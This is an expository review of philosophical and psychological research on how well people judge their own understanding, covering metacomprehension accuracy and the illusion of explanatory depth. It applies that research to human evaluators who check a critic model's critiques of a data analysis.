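For the first premise, Trout cites an experiment in which people named the most frequent cause of death in the United States and gave odds that they were correct. Those who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, though such odds imply 99%. In another study, people estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates three to six months after the trip, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering them as more accurate than they had been. The reader of a critique is in a similar position, because a flaw that someone has just pointed out can seem obvious.

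These results show that people are overconfident, but their confidence can still be informative. In the experiment on causes of death, people who gave odds between 10,000 and 1,000,000 to 1 were right only 85% to 90% of the time, but that was still more often than those who gave 100 to 1. A feeling of understanding is evidence of understanding if people have it more often when they understand than when they don't. Suppose that half of all evaluators understand a flaw, and that the feeling occurs in 90% of those who do and 70% of those who don't. Among evaluators with the feeling, 56% would then understand the flaw (0.45 / 0.80), compared with 50% overall. Trout's conclusion is too strong if it means that the feeling has no value as evidence, but a signal as weak as the one in this example could not replace a test. The strength of the signal in real readers would have to be measured.

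Trout concedes that the feeling has sometimes accompanied very secure explanations, such as Darwin's account of the origin of species. Ylikoski faults him for citing no studies of how people judge explanations, and for relying on a general overconfidence effect that other researchers have disputed on methodological grounds. Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is highly fallible, but thinks it is useful. People can use it to judge when they know enough to act and, when it is absent, when to hold off, and the pleasure of satisfied curiosity motivates them to learn. Trout also thinks the feeling is a cue to stop, but he considers this dangerous because people may stop before considering other explanations. Stopping too early is the more serious risk for an evaluator working through a queue of critiques.

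The absence of a feeling of understanding might be a more reliable sign than its presence. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can understand something without being aware that they do. If so, an evaluator who sincerely reports being lost is always right, though one who reports understanding may be wrong. Grimm argues that people can learn much less about their understanding through reflection, because understanding requires an accurate picture of how things depend on one another, and an evaluator cannot confirm that accuracy just by examining their own mind. Ylikoski likewise thinks that people sometimes understand without feeling that they do, so even "I didn't follow this" can be mistaken.

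De Regt's *Discussion note* (2004), a reply to Trout, defended understanding as relevant to scientific knowledge. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* answered that de Regt had fundamentally misread Trout's proposal. The disagreement does not support self-report as evidence of understanding, because de Regt separates understanding from the feeling of it and regards the feeling as neither necessary nor sufficient.

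### Understanding the critique and understanding the flaw

The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the vehicle of understanding from its object. When someone uses a map to understand how the streets of Midtown Manhattan are laid out, the map is the vehicle and the streets are the object. For an evaluator, the critique is the vehicle and the flaw in the analysis is the object. An evaluator may read a critique correctly and still draw conclusions about the analysis that the critique does not support.

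In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this kind of mistake with explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one detail, such as the rate of on-time payments, changed and everything else stayed the same. When the researchers asked which details had mattered most to the applicant's current score, all nine worked out an answer from the curves, for instance by picking the steepest. The curves could not answer this question because they show how the score responds to a change, not how much each current value contributed to it.

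Giving people the missing information did not reliably correct them. When participants saw three kinds of explanation side by side, one participant took a ranking from the curves and confirmed it with a chart of each detail's contribution. The chart was the right source for the ranking, but the participant treated the agreement as proof that the ranking could be read from the curves too.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each answered ten questions about new applicants, using either the curves or the chart of contributions. The explanation was enough to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question. Participants who had the chart and no further help answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. Those who had the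 curves recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable ones.

Other participants first asked a chatbot questions but could not use it during the test. One version of the chatbot told them when the explanation could not answer a question and why. Participants who had used this version recognized 49.7% of unanswerable questions for the chart and 34.3% for the curves. A fuller version also gave an explanation that could answer the question, and participants who had used it recognized 65.7% for the chart and 60.6% for the curves.

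Some of this gain could come from a greater willingness to choose "cannot tell". About three-quarters of the questions that people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation, so they had often been told that it could not help. But greater willingness alone would have lowered scores on the answerable questions, and those scores rose to 80.4% with the chart, so the improvement probably reflects better understanding, at least in part. Recognition more than doubled, but ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups.

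Evaluators can similarly draw conclusions that a critique doesn't support. An evaluator who learns that the selection used the held-out labels might conclude that none of the 5,000 measurements has anything to do with the disease. That is true in the example, but it doesn't follow from the critique. The flaw makes the 3% worthless as evidence, but we still don't know how a test without the flaw would turn out. In the breast cancer study, the gene-based predictor lost much, but not all, of its weight after the correction. Xuan and colleagues recommend that tests of comprehension include questions that can't be answered from the explanation. A test for evaluators could include the question of whether the critique shows that the measurements are useless.

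### When a false critique makes sense

A critique can also be wrong about the analysis, as the objection about held-out labels was when the critic model repeated it for the second analysis, which selected predictors by variance. There was no flaw to understand, but an evaluator could still understand the critique. Understanding and truth combine in four ways:

| | Evaluator understands the critique | Evaluator does not understand it |
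|---|---|---|
| **Critique is true** | Can say why the flaw matters and where it would recur | May accept it on trust or because it resembles a familiar rule |
| **Critique is false** | Can say what would be wrong if the objection were true, but may still accept it | May accept it for the same reasons, or reject it by luck |

Suppose Ruth receives only a short summary of the second analysis, and the summary does not mention how the predictors were chosen. She could explain why using the held-out labels would spoil the test, predict how large the effect might be and describe other analyses with the same problem. She could still accept the critique, because nothing in the summary shows that it is false. She fully understands the critique, but her understanding does not establish that it is valid.

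Understanding the flaw helps Ruth most when the critic's reasoning is bad. If the critic objected that the classifiers in different rounds were trained on mostly the same people, she would know that this is normal in cross-validation and does not reveal the label of the person left out. She would also know what to check. The objection about labels depends on whether the selection step used them, so with access to the code she could go straight to the relevant lines, while Daniel might read the same code without knowing which lines mattered.

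It helps much less when the critic misreports a fact that the evaluator cannot check, or when the evaluator shares the critic's mistaken belief. Someone who thinks that any selection before cross-validation is illegitimate would find the false critique coherent. Trout observes that people judge plausibility by the theories they already hold, so bad explanations look plausible to someone who holds a bad theory.

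Trout also describes a trick to play on a colleague who finds every result in psychology obvious. Psychologists have found that a person is less likely to help someone in trouble when more bystanders are present. The trick is to tell the colleague the opposite, wait for them to explain why it is obvious, and then reveal the real result. This is not an experiment, but it shows why a fluent explanation is not enough evidence of understanding. An evaluator could explain a false critique just as fluently and get full marks for comprehension, so a test also needs critiques that the testers know to be wrong.

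## How accurately readers judge their own understanding

Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured how closely readers' judgments of their own understanding match their test results, and have found a weak connection. The average reader can tell which of two texts they understood better about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

### The standard experiment

Maki and Berry (1984) and Glenberg and Epstein (1985) established the method most later researchers have used. Each participant reads several texts, predicts how well they will do on a test of each one, and then takes the tests. The researchers correlate each person's predictions with that person's scores, then average the correlations across participants.

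In *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019) used six texts of 650 to 900 words on antibiotics, evolution, volcanoes, intelligence tests, ice ages and monetary policy. In their first experiment, students predicted after each text how many of five questions they would answer correctly. They started the tests only after making all six predictions.

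The researchers wrote two multiple-choice tests for each text, one of memory and one of inference. Students could answer a memory question by recalling a single sentence, such as the statement that more than half of the world's volcanoes encircle the Pacific. To answer an inference question, they had to work out something the text did not state. For example, students had to choose the least likely place for a volcano. According to the text, most volcanoes lie on the edges of continents, along island chains or beneath the sea, so the best answer was the middle of a continent. For other inference questions, students had to apply a claim to a new case or predict what would happen if one link in a chain of causes were missing.

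The two kinds of question measure different things. In a separate group of readers, scores on open questions about how and why things happen correlated at 0.52 with scores on the inference tests, but at only 0.06 with scores on the memory tests. A reader who remembers a text well may therefore be no better than others at explaining what it describes.

### Relative and absolute accuracy

Suppose an evaluator reads five critiques, predicts a score for each on a five-question test, and then takes the tests.

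| Critique | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 2 |

Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted scores are to the actual ones. Here the predictions are off by an average of 1.6 points. But the predicted and actual scores both average 3, so the evaluator is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall.

Relative accuracy is how well an evaluator's predictions distinguish the critiques they understood better from those they understood worse. This evaluator expected to do best on A and second worst on D, but scored higher on D than on A. Someone with the right level of confidence overall can still be wrong about which critiques they understood.

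Both kinds of accuracy matter in evaluation. An evaluator with good relative accuracy can tell which critiques they understood least, and so which to reread or pass to a colleague. But they may not have understood any of the critiques well enough to judge them, and they would recognize this only if they also had good absolute accuracy.

Most metacomprehension researchers focus on relative accuracy, because absolute accuracy also depends on how well people do on the test. Suppose a reader always predicts a score of 4. If their actual score rises from 2 to 3, their prediction error halves, though they have become no better at judging themselves.

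### Calculating gamma

The most common measure of relative accuracy is gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it, take every possible pair of critiques and check whether the one with the higher predicted score also has the higher actual score. A pair is concordant if it does and discordant if the order is reversed. Pairs with a tie in either column do not count. If *C* is the number of concordant pairs and *D* the number of discordant pairs, then

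gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

The five critiques in the table form ten pairs. Six are concordant: A and C, A and E, B and C, B and D, B and E, and D and E. The other four are discordant: A and B, A and D, C and D, and C and E. Gamma is therefore (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2.

Gamma is easier to interpret as the share of untied pairs that a person puts in the right order. If this share is *s*, then the share in the wrong order is 1 − *s*, and gamma is the difference between them, 2*s* − 1. Rearranging gives

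*s* = (1 + gamma) / 2.

A gamma of 0.2 means that readers order 60 of 100 pairs correctly, compared with the 50 expected from guessing (a gamma of zero).

A result based on five critiques is weak evidence about an individual evaluator. Five different scores can be ordered in 120 ways, and 49 of these give a gamma of at least 0.2. An evaluator whose predictions were unrelated to their understanding would therefore reach 0.2 or higher 41% of the time. Researchers can detect weak relationships only because they average over many people.

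Gamma also ignores the size of the differences, so confusing a score of 5 with a 4 counts as much as confusing a 5 with a 1. Griffin and colleagues therefore preferred the Pearson correlation, which accounts for size and is 0.3 in the example. They found the same pattern of results with both measures. Neither can be calculated for someone who gives every text the same rating.

### How accurate readers are

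The meta-analysis *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) covered 145 groups of participants from 94 studies. It found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26) between readers' judgments of their understanding and their test scores. If we treat this correlation as a gamma, readers put 62 of 100 untied pairs of texts in the right order. Earlier reviews had reported averages of around 0.27, or between 63 and 64 pairs in 100. Another meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), described learners as "strikingly poor" at monitoring their understanding of texts.

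Suppose a supervisor can send only one of two critiques to a second reader, and picks the one the evaluator reports understanding less well. At the average level of accuracy, the supervisor would pick the wrong one 38 times in 100. The evaluator's report is better than chance, but a poor basis for deciding which verdicts to trust.

People are better at judging some kinds of learning than others. When they study word pairs and predict a little later which ones they will recall, their relative accuracy can be almost perfect. Griffin and colleagues suggest this is partly because the question is clearer. Everyone knows what it means to recall the word that went with "dog", but readers may have different ideas of what it means to understand a passage about digestion.

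People judge which texts they have understood even less accurately when the texts resemble each other. In two experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to read a set of texts that shared either a lot of content or little. Those whose texts shared little were about as accurate as readers in earlier studies, while those whose texts overlapped were significantly less accurate, by between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The two groups had similar average ratings and test scores, so the overlap did not make the texts seem harder or reduce understanding.

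This matters because evaluators often read batches of similar critiques. A critic model might raise five objections to one data analysis, all involving the same predictors, labels and test cases. An evaluator who understood three of them may have particular trouble telling which two they didn't understand. Waiting until the end of the batch to rate them might not help, because in the second experiment, readers of overlapping texts also rated their understanding after finishing the whole set, with the same result.

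### Whether better learners judge themselves better

The most capable evaluators may not be the best judges of their own understanding. In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined data from 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied images, word lists or pairs of words and predicted which they would remember. People who remembered more tended to have slightly lower relative accuracy, with a correlation of −0.10 between the two. In a later experiment with 481 people learning Swahili words, the correlation was −0.27.

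Hu and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence about difficult items. Strong learners recalled many words that they had expected to forget, so their predictions ranked those words wrongly relative to the rest. Their absolute accuracy was still better than that of weak learners. In the Swahili experiment, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their results by 32 percentage points, while the highest-scoring quarter underestimated theirs by 13. Some of that contrast may be a statistical artefact, since people with extreme scores usually make less extreme predictions.

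None of these experiments tested how well people understood texts, so they don't show that experts misjudge how well they have understood a critique. Earlier studies had often found that good learners were also good at judging what they knew, but Hu and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests can create this result. Weak learners guess more often, and a lucky guess on an item they correctly marked as unknown makes that judgment count as wrong. Most of the text experiments described here also used short tests, so the same problem could affect comparisons between strong and weak readers. An evaluator's skill is therefore not a good enough reason to skip checking their understanding.

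### What readers base their judgments on

The main explanation for poor accuracy is that readers cannot observe their own understanding directly. They infer it from cues, and they misjudge it when the cues have little to do with what the test measures.

Some of the cues readers use to judge their understanding are available before reading, such as interest in the topic, familiarity with it, or a belief that they are good at the subject. The length of a text or the size of its type can also serve as a cue. Other cues come from reading, including how easy the text was to read and how many details the reader can recall. These depend on the particular text, but they mostly reflect memory of its wording and statements. A test of inference depends instead on the situation model, the reader's mental picture of what the text describes. Better cues for judging readiness for such a test would be whether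 the reader can explain how two ideas are connected, or whether a conclusion seemed to follow from the rest of the text.

Several cues could mislead Daniel about how well he understands the critique of the 100 predictors. He recognises the phrase "held-out cases", the sentence is short, and he can repeat it without looking. He might rate his understanding highly without having tried to say why the labels matter. Ruth has to follow one person's label from the selection step into the test, which takes more work. People often treat mental effort as a sign that they are learning badly, even when they are not, so she might rate her understanding lower than Daniel rates his.

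Griffin and colleagues found that students' predictions of their test scores normally reflect memory more than understanding. When students knew only that a test was coming, their predictions matched their memory scores better than their inference scores. In a 2010 study by Thiede and colleagues, most readers reported judging their understanding by what they remembered or by superficial cues. The minority who said they judged it by whether they could link the ideas in a text were more accurate. Jaeger and Wiley confirmed in 2014 that readers who judged themselves this way predicted their inference scores better, but not their memory scores. These studies relied on readers' own accounts of how they judged themselves, which may not be reliable either.

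People may not search their memory very far when they judge their understanding. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, Hausman and Kubik (2023) had adults read five short passages about minerals. After the last passage, some participants rated their confidence about particular terms. The ratings did not improve their test results a week later, even when the researchers had first told participants to recall the passages silently. Participants may have only checked whether each term felt familiar, or they may have tried to recall the passages and mostly failed. The test measured memory for facts stated in the passages, but the result gives little reason to hope that evaluators will understand a critique better just because a form asks them to rate their understanding.

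### What improves accuracy

If poor cues are the problem, leading readers to use better ones should make them more accurate. A meta-analysis of attempts to do this covered 28 effects from 17 publications, with 2,236 school and university students. On average, the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.14 without help and 0.41 with it. Interpreted as gamma, these correlations mean that the number of pairs in the right order rose from 57 to about 70 out of 100. The 0.14 is lower than the overall average of 0.24, probably because this analysis included only tests that required inference or application.

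The table gives the improvement in relative accuracy for each method, in standard deviations.

| Method | Improvement | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting an inference test | 0.84 | 0.40 to 1.27 | 3 |
| Completing diagrams after a delay | 0.72 | 0.22 to 1.21 | 2 |
| Writing summaries after a delay | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.77 | 6 |
| Drawing concept maps while reading | 0.47 | −0.08 to 1.03 | 2 |
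| Listing keywords after a delay | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.61 | 7 |
| Self-explaining while reading | 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.89 | 2 |
| Rereading | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.61 | 6 |

The ranking is uncertain because the differences between the methods could be due to chance. The effects of concept maps (diagrams readers draw to show the connections between ideas) and self-explaining were not statistically significant in this analysis, since both intervals include zero. Both experiments on concept maps found an improvement of about the same size, but only one of the two on self-explaining found a clear benefit, and the other found none. The average improvement across all methods was 0.46, or 0.41 after a correction for small studies with weak results that may never have been published.

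Rereading helps some people more than others to judge their own understanding. On a first reading, people may be too busy following the text to notice where they get lost. In one experiment, readers with limited working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) judged their understanding less accurately than others after one reading but caught up after a second. Other experiments found no benefit from rereading. Rereading a one-sentence critique may do little more than make it familiar.

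The methods improved understanding much less than they improved self-judgment. Test scores rose by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations, and writing summaries or keywords after a delay did not raise them, so readers can learn that they have not understood a text without understanding it any better.

That knowledge is still valuable if the reader can act on it. In a 2016 study described by Griffin and colleagues, students in a research methods course learned to expect questions about connections between ideas and to explain the readings to themselves. They judged their understanding more accurately than other students did. When they could restudy the readings, they used better strategies and scored higher on the course quizzes. An evaluator who notices that a critique makes no sense to them could similarly reread it, ask the critic model a question or leave the verdict to someone else.

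### Why summaries and keywords work after a delay

Immediately after reading, people remember much of the wording and many of the individual statements. They can write a summary from these even if they don't understand how the statements fit together, and the ease of writing it gives them false confidence. Memory of the wording fades quickly, while the situation model lasts longer, so people who write the summary later, after reading several other texts, have to rely more on the situation model. If that model is poor, the summary is hard to write, which is a useful sign that they didn't understand the text well.

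In the 2010 study by Thiede and colleagues, people who wrote summaries immediately and people who wrote them later both reported judging their understanding by how much they could recall. This cue led to accurate predictions only for those who wrote later, so the delay had made the same strategy work better.

Delaying a rating does not by itself make it more accurate. In a 2005 study, readers who waited without writing anything were no more accurate, and neither were those who thought about the text or read keywords someone else had chosen. To improve, they had to produce something from memory. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that delayed judgments were less accurate than immediate ones among 70 Chinese undergraduates. The study did not compare summaries or keywords, so it does not contradict the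 research on writing after a delay, but it suggests that making evaluators wait before they rate their understanding could make their ratings less accurate.

The quality of what people write probably matters too. Keywords that name minor details reveal little about whether a person grasped the main idea. Tasks done after a delay improved accuracy by 0.62 standard deviations for university students and 0.31 for schoolchildren, a difference just short of statistical significance. Adult evaluators might therefore benefit as much as university students did, but critiques are often much shorter than the texts in these experiments. Daniel could easily remember a one-sentence critique for an hour, so it might be better to have him write down why the flaw matters, which he could not do by repeating the sentence.

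### Expecting an inference test

Telling readers what kind of test to expect took the least effort of any method and produced the largest improvement. Griffin and colleagues tested this in four experiments with undergraduates. The first split 120 students equally among three groups. One group was told that the tests would measure memory for details and answered sample memory questions. Another was told that the tests would measure "their ability to make connections across different parts of the text" and answered sample inference questions. The third was told only that there would be tests. The sample questions were about practice texts on other topics, so they revealed nothing about the six main texts, on which all the students later took both kinds of test.

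Students who expected inference questions predicted their inference scores more accurately than their memory scores, by 0.69 standard deviations. The other two groups predicted their memory scores more accurately, by 0.89 standard deviations for students who expected memory questions and 0.39 for students who were not told what to expect. The students who were not told seem to have assumed that understanding a text meant remembering it.

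The second experiment separated the description of the test from the sample questions. The description alone changed what the students' predictions reflected, but the sample questions alone did not. Griffin and colleagues suspect that students without a description mistook the inference questions for difficult memory questions. If so, evaluators who are given only a few sample questions may not see what the questions are for.

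In the third experiment, 72 students received the description and samples after they had finished reading but before they made their predictions. Those who expected an inference test still predicted their inference scores better than their memory scores, by 0.57 standard deviations. Since the information came too late to change how they read the texts, it must have changed which cues they used to judge themselves. For example, they may have focused less on how much they could recall and more on whether the ideas had made sense together. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, so advance notice may also help readers pay attention to the right things as they read.

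The fourth experiment combined this method with self-explanation. Each method improved accuracy on its own, and students who had both were more accurate than those who had only one. This supports the view that self-explanation gives readers better cues and the expected test leads them to choose those cues.

The same idea would be simple to apply to critiques. Before evaluators rate their understanding, they could be told that they will have to judge whether the flaw also occurs in an analysis they have not seen. Daniel might then ask himself what he would look for in that analysis and realize he doesn't know. But the evidence for such a large benefit is narrow, because all three effects in the meta-analysis came from the experiments by Griffin and colleagues, which used the same texts. It is also unclear how long the benefit would last if evaluators were repeatedly told to expect a test but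 never had to take one.

### Limits for evaluators

In nearly all of this research, students read explanatory texts and then answered questions without access to the texts. An evaluator, however, normally has the critique and the AI's output on the screen. In a study that Griffin and colleagues used to check their questions, having the text available greatly improved people's memory scores but not their inference scores. An evaluator who can see the critique might therefore find it even easier to repeat its claims but still be unable to work out what follows from them.

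The texts in these experiments were also meant to be true, but a critique may be false, and an evaluator may still be right to think they understood it.

Short tests make readers look worse at judging their own understanding than they are. Researchers typically use five or six questions per text, because it is hard to write more inference questions about a short passage. Suppose a reader would correctly answer 80% of all possible questions about one text and 60% about another. On tests of five questions each, the scores will be tied 21% of the time and in the wrong order 14% of the time. Even a reader who always knew which text they had understood better would agree with the scores on only 82% of untied pairs, which gives a gamma of 0.64.

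If every pair of texts were like this one, we could correct the averages for the noise. The overall average of 0.24 would then mean that readers correctly judged which text they had understood better in about 69 of 100 pairs, and the average of 0.41 after help would mean about 82. The true figures depend on how much people's understanding varies from text to text, which we can't tell from these averages. But the calculation suggests that readers know somewhat more about their own understanding than the published correlations imply, and that the better methods may help considerably.

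Other features of the research could make people look more accurate than evaluators would be. Researchers have to exclude anyone who gives the same rating to everything, as 18 of 120 people did in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments. An evaluator who reports understanding every critique equally well would therefore be missing from the averages, even though a supervisor would particularly want to check such a person. Researchers have also rarely studied whether these methods improve absolute accuracy, so there is little evidence that they would help evaluators recognise when they have understood too little to give a verdict.

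People judge themselves more accurately after a test than before it, because they can go by how answering the questions went. Trying to answer a question about the flaw would give an evaluator a better basis for self-judgment than reading the critique, and would also give the supervisor an answer to mark.

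## The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's overestimate of how well they understand something before they try to explain how it works. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after asking people about everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. Trying to explain a device gives people a better basis for judging their understanding, much as answering a test question does, and they usually conclude that they understand less than they thought.

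### The original experiment

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

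Participants re-rated their understanding throughout the procedure. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) reused this procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* and described the five ratings.

| Rating | When | What the participant rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before explaining anything | Present understanding |
| 2 | After writing an explanation | Present understanding |
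| 3 | After the diagnostic question | Present understanding |
| 4 | After the expert's explanation | Understanding before reading it |
| 5 | After the expert's explanation | Understanding now |

The illusion appears as a drop between people's first rating of their own understanding and their later ratings. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz took the third rating as the best estimate of what people knew, because by then people had been asked a question such as how pulling the handle of an air pump draws air into the chamber. But the third rating is still a self-rating, so the drop shows only that people changed their minds about how well they understood. Checking whether they were right to do so requires scoring their explanations separately.

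An evaluator who has just read a critique is in the same position as a participant giving the fifth rating. Participants in the original procedure didn't have to explain the device again after that rating, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate it was.

Mills and Keil reported the illusion in children in 2004, and other researchers have found it in experts as well as novices. Even an expert evaluator's first rating may therefore be wrong.

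### Why mechanisms are easy to overrate

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, and of film plots much less than their knowledge of mechanisms. They found no overestimate for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. General overconfidence would have raised all of these ratings, so something about mechanisms must add to the overestimate.

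They proposed several causes. One is that people can see many of a device's parts while using it, and mistake what they could work out by looking at the device for what they already know. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible mechanisms. Another is that knowing how something works at one level feels like knowing the level below. Someone who knows that a zipper's slider joins the two rows of teeth may feel they also know how it joins them.

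Explanations also have no obvious end point. Someone trying to recall the capital of Peru either produces a name or doesn't, but an explanation of how a zipper works can always go deeper, so it is hard to say in advance what a complete one would contain. Finally, people often tell stories and follow recipes but rarely explain mechanisms, so they have few chances to discover that they can't explain them.

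Most of these causes could apply to critiques, though this is an inference from experiments on other material. Daniel has the critique and the analysis on his screen, like someone with the zipper in front of them. He knows that the selection used the wrong people's labels, and he may mistake this for knowing how those labels lowered the reported error. He has to judge the critique but never has to explain the flaw.

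Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected a simpler cause, an ambiguous question. People asked how well they understand a zipper may think of what it does, and discover only later that the researchers meant how its parts interact. They tested this by having 83 students rate 15 devices and explain two, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students first rated their general understanding, and others rated how well they understood the physical workings. The second group's ratings fell less, by 0.6 standard deviations. The analysis treated each student's ratings of the two devices as if they came from different people, which overstates its precision, but the effect was also significant for each device separately.

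*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) supports the same account. In its example, someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. People rating their own understanding may likewise replace a hard question about mechanism with an easier one about use. Wording that draws attention to the mechanism lowers their ratings before they have explained anything.

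The wording of an evaluator's rating form may therefore matter. If the form asks Daniel whether he understands the critique, he can truthfully answer that he knows what it does, which is to discredit the 3% error rate. He would find it harder to give himself a high rating if the form asked how well he could trace one person's label from the selection step to that figure. Better wording might remove part of the illusion with very little effort, but Daniel would still be rating his own understanding.

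### Explaining a policy without changing one's mind

A drop in people's sense of understanding would be more useful if it also made them reconsider their verdicts. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported something like this for political opinions. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them would work. Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The drop was modest, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation between people, but it appeared for all six policies.

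Opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among those who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a maximum of 3. The change was very small for two of the policies, merit pay for teachers and a higher retirement age.

In the second experiment, some participants explained how a policy would work and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons lowered people's sense of understanding much less than explaining did, and the drop occurred mainly among those who couldn't think of any reason. Listing reasons also didn't change opinions. Fernbach and colleagues point out that a reason can rest on values, hearsay or a general principle, none of which requires much knowledge of the policy.

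The effect on opinions has not replicated. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining how a policy worked, but their positions were as extreme as before. FORRT's catalogue of replications also lists a second failed replication of *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

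These results suggest two cautions for evaluation forms, although no participant judged a critique. Asking evaluators for their reasons may not expose a lack of understanding, since Daniel could write "test data must stay separate from training data" and feel just as confident as before. Asking him to explain the mechanism might make him less confident, but he might still mark the critique "valid".

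### Explaining something unrelated

Meyers and colleagues found in 2023 that explaining one phenomenon also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of an unrelated one. This casts doubt on the usual account of the illusion, which is that people who try to explain something, such as a zipper, discover a specific gap in their knowledge of it. On that account, a large fall in an evaluator's rating of their own understanding after explaining a critique would be a sign that they had misunderstood it.

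A University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, examined this result in six preregistered experiments and a reanalysis of earlier data. Participants consistently lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained, such as speedometers after explaining helicopters or zippers. The lower ratings for speedometers can't have come from discovering a missing fact about speedometers while explaining zippers.

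The thesis concludes that failing to explain something makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it and, for a while, feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Evidence for the first effect comes from ChatGPT's scores of the explanations' quality. People lowered their self-ratings more when their first ratings had been well above those scores, but only for the things they had explained. Some of that correlation may be arithmetic, because the drop in self-rating and the gap between self-rating and score are both calculated from the same first rating.

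Ratings also depended on what else people were asked to consider. When the researchers included procedures in a design that had previously produced the illusion, it disappeared altogether. People showed no illusion about common procedures, matching the 2002 results, but they did show it about film plots, contrary to the earlier finding.

Asking someone to explain a critique is a poor way to diagnose a particular misunderstanding if the only evidence is a lower self-rating afterward. Suppose Daniel rates his understanding of five critiques at 6 each, explains the one about the 100 predictors, and then lowers that rating to 4. If he also lowers the other four ratings to 5, about half of the two-point drop is a general loss of confidence. A supervisor who saw only the rating for the critique he explained would attribute the whole drop to the predictors. Ruth might also lower her rating by a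 point after giving a correct but laborious explanation.

Comparing the explained critique with the unexplained ones would correct for the general effect, so it would be better than using the raw fall in ratings. But no one has tried this with critiques, and it would still only compare how well Daniel feels he understands them. His written explanation is more direct evidence of what he has misunderstood, provided someone reads it.

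A result from Silk-Eglit and Kurtz is consistent with this. Some of their students compared each device with similar things before explaining it, such as a zipper with buttons and Velcro. The researchers expected this to improve the explanations and raise students' later ratings of their own understanding, but the ratings fell further than in the group that had only described the device's appearance. The comparison may have shown students how much there was to explain. Nobody independently marked the explanations, so students' understanding could have improved even as their ratings of it fell.

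### After reading an AI's explanation

In most of these experiments, people rated knowledge they already had, whereas an evaluator rates an understanding they have just acquired from an AI. Aslanov and Felmer (2025) came close to reproducing the evaluator's situation in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work, for which ChatGPT had written explanations in advance. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned those explanations. Another group read the same texts without knowing where they came from, and a third read nothing. The students then rated how well they could explain the answers, wrote explanations, and rated those.

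Ratings fell most in the chatbot group. On a seven-point scale, they fell 0.54 points more than among students who read the same texts without knowing their origin (p = 0.03), and 0.90 points more than among students who read nothing. It follows that ratings fell only about 0.36 points more among students who read the texts than among those who read nothing. The two reported differences had standard errors of 0.25, and if the 0.36-point difference was about as uncertain, it could easily be due to chance. Using the chatbot had a clearer effect than reading the texts alone.

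*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, adds that the chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations than the group that read the same texts directly. The chatbot group's ratings may have fallen further partly because those students had learned less. The experiment can't isolate the cause, since they both asked for the explanations and knew that an AI had supplied them. Evaluators usually know that an AI wrote the critique, but many of them never asked it anything, so it is unclear how much of the effect would carry over.

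Believing that someone else understands a subject may raise people's ratings of their own understanding. Brown University (2016) reported experiments in which people read brief descriptions of phenomena and learned whether scientists understood them. In the fourth, with 257 volunteers, the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. People still rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10, against 1.90). The difference is small, but the volunteers had received no explanation that could justify it. An evaluator who believes that the critic model has understood the analysis might likewise overrate their own understanding of it.

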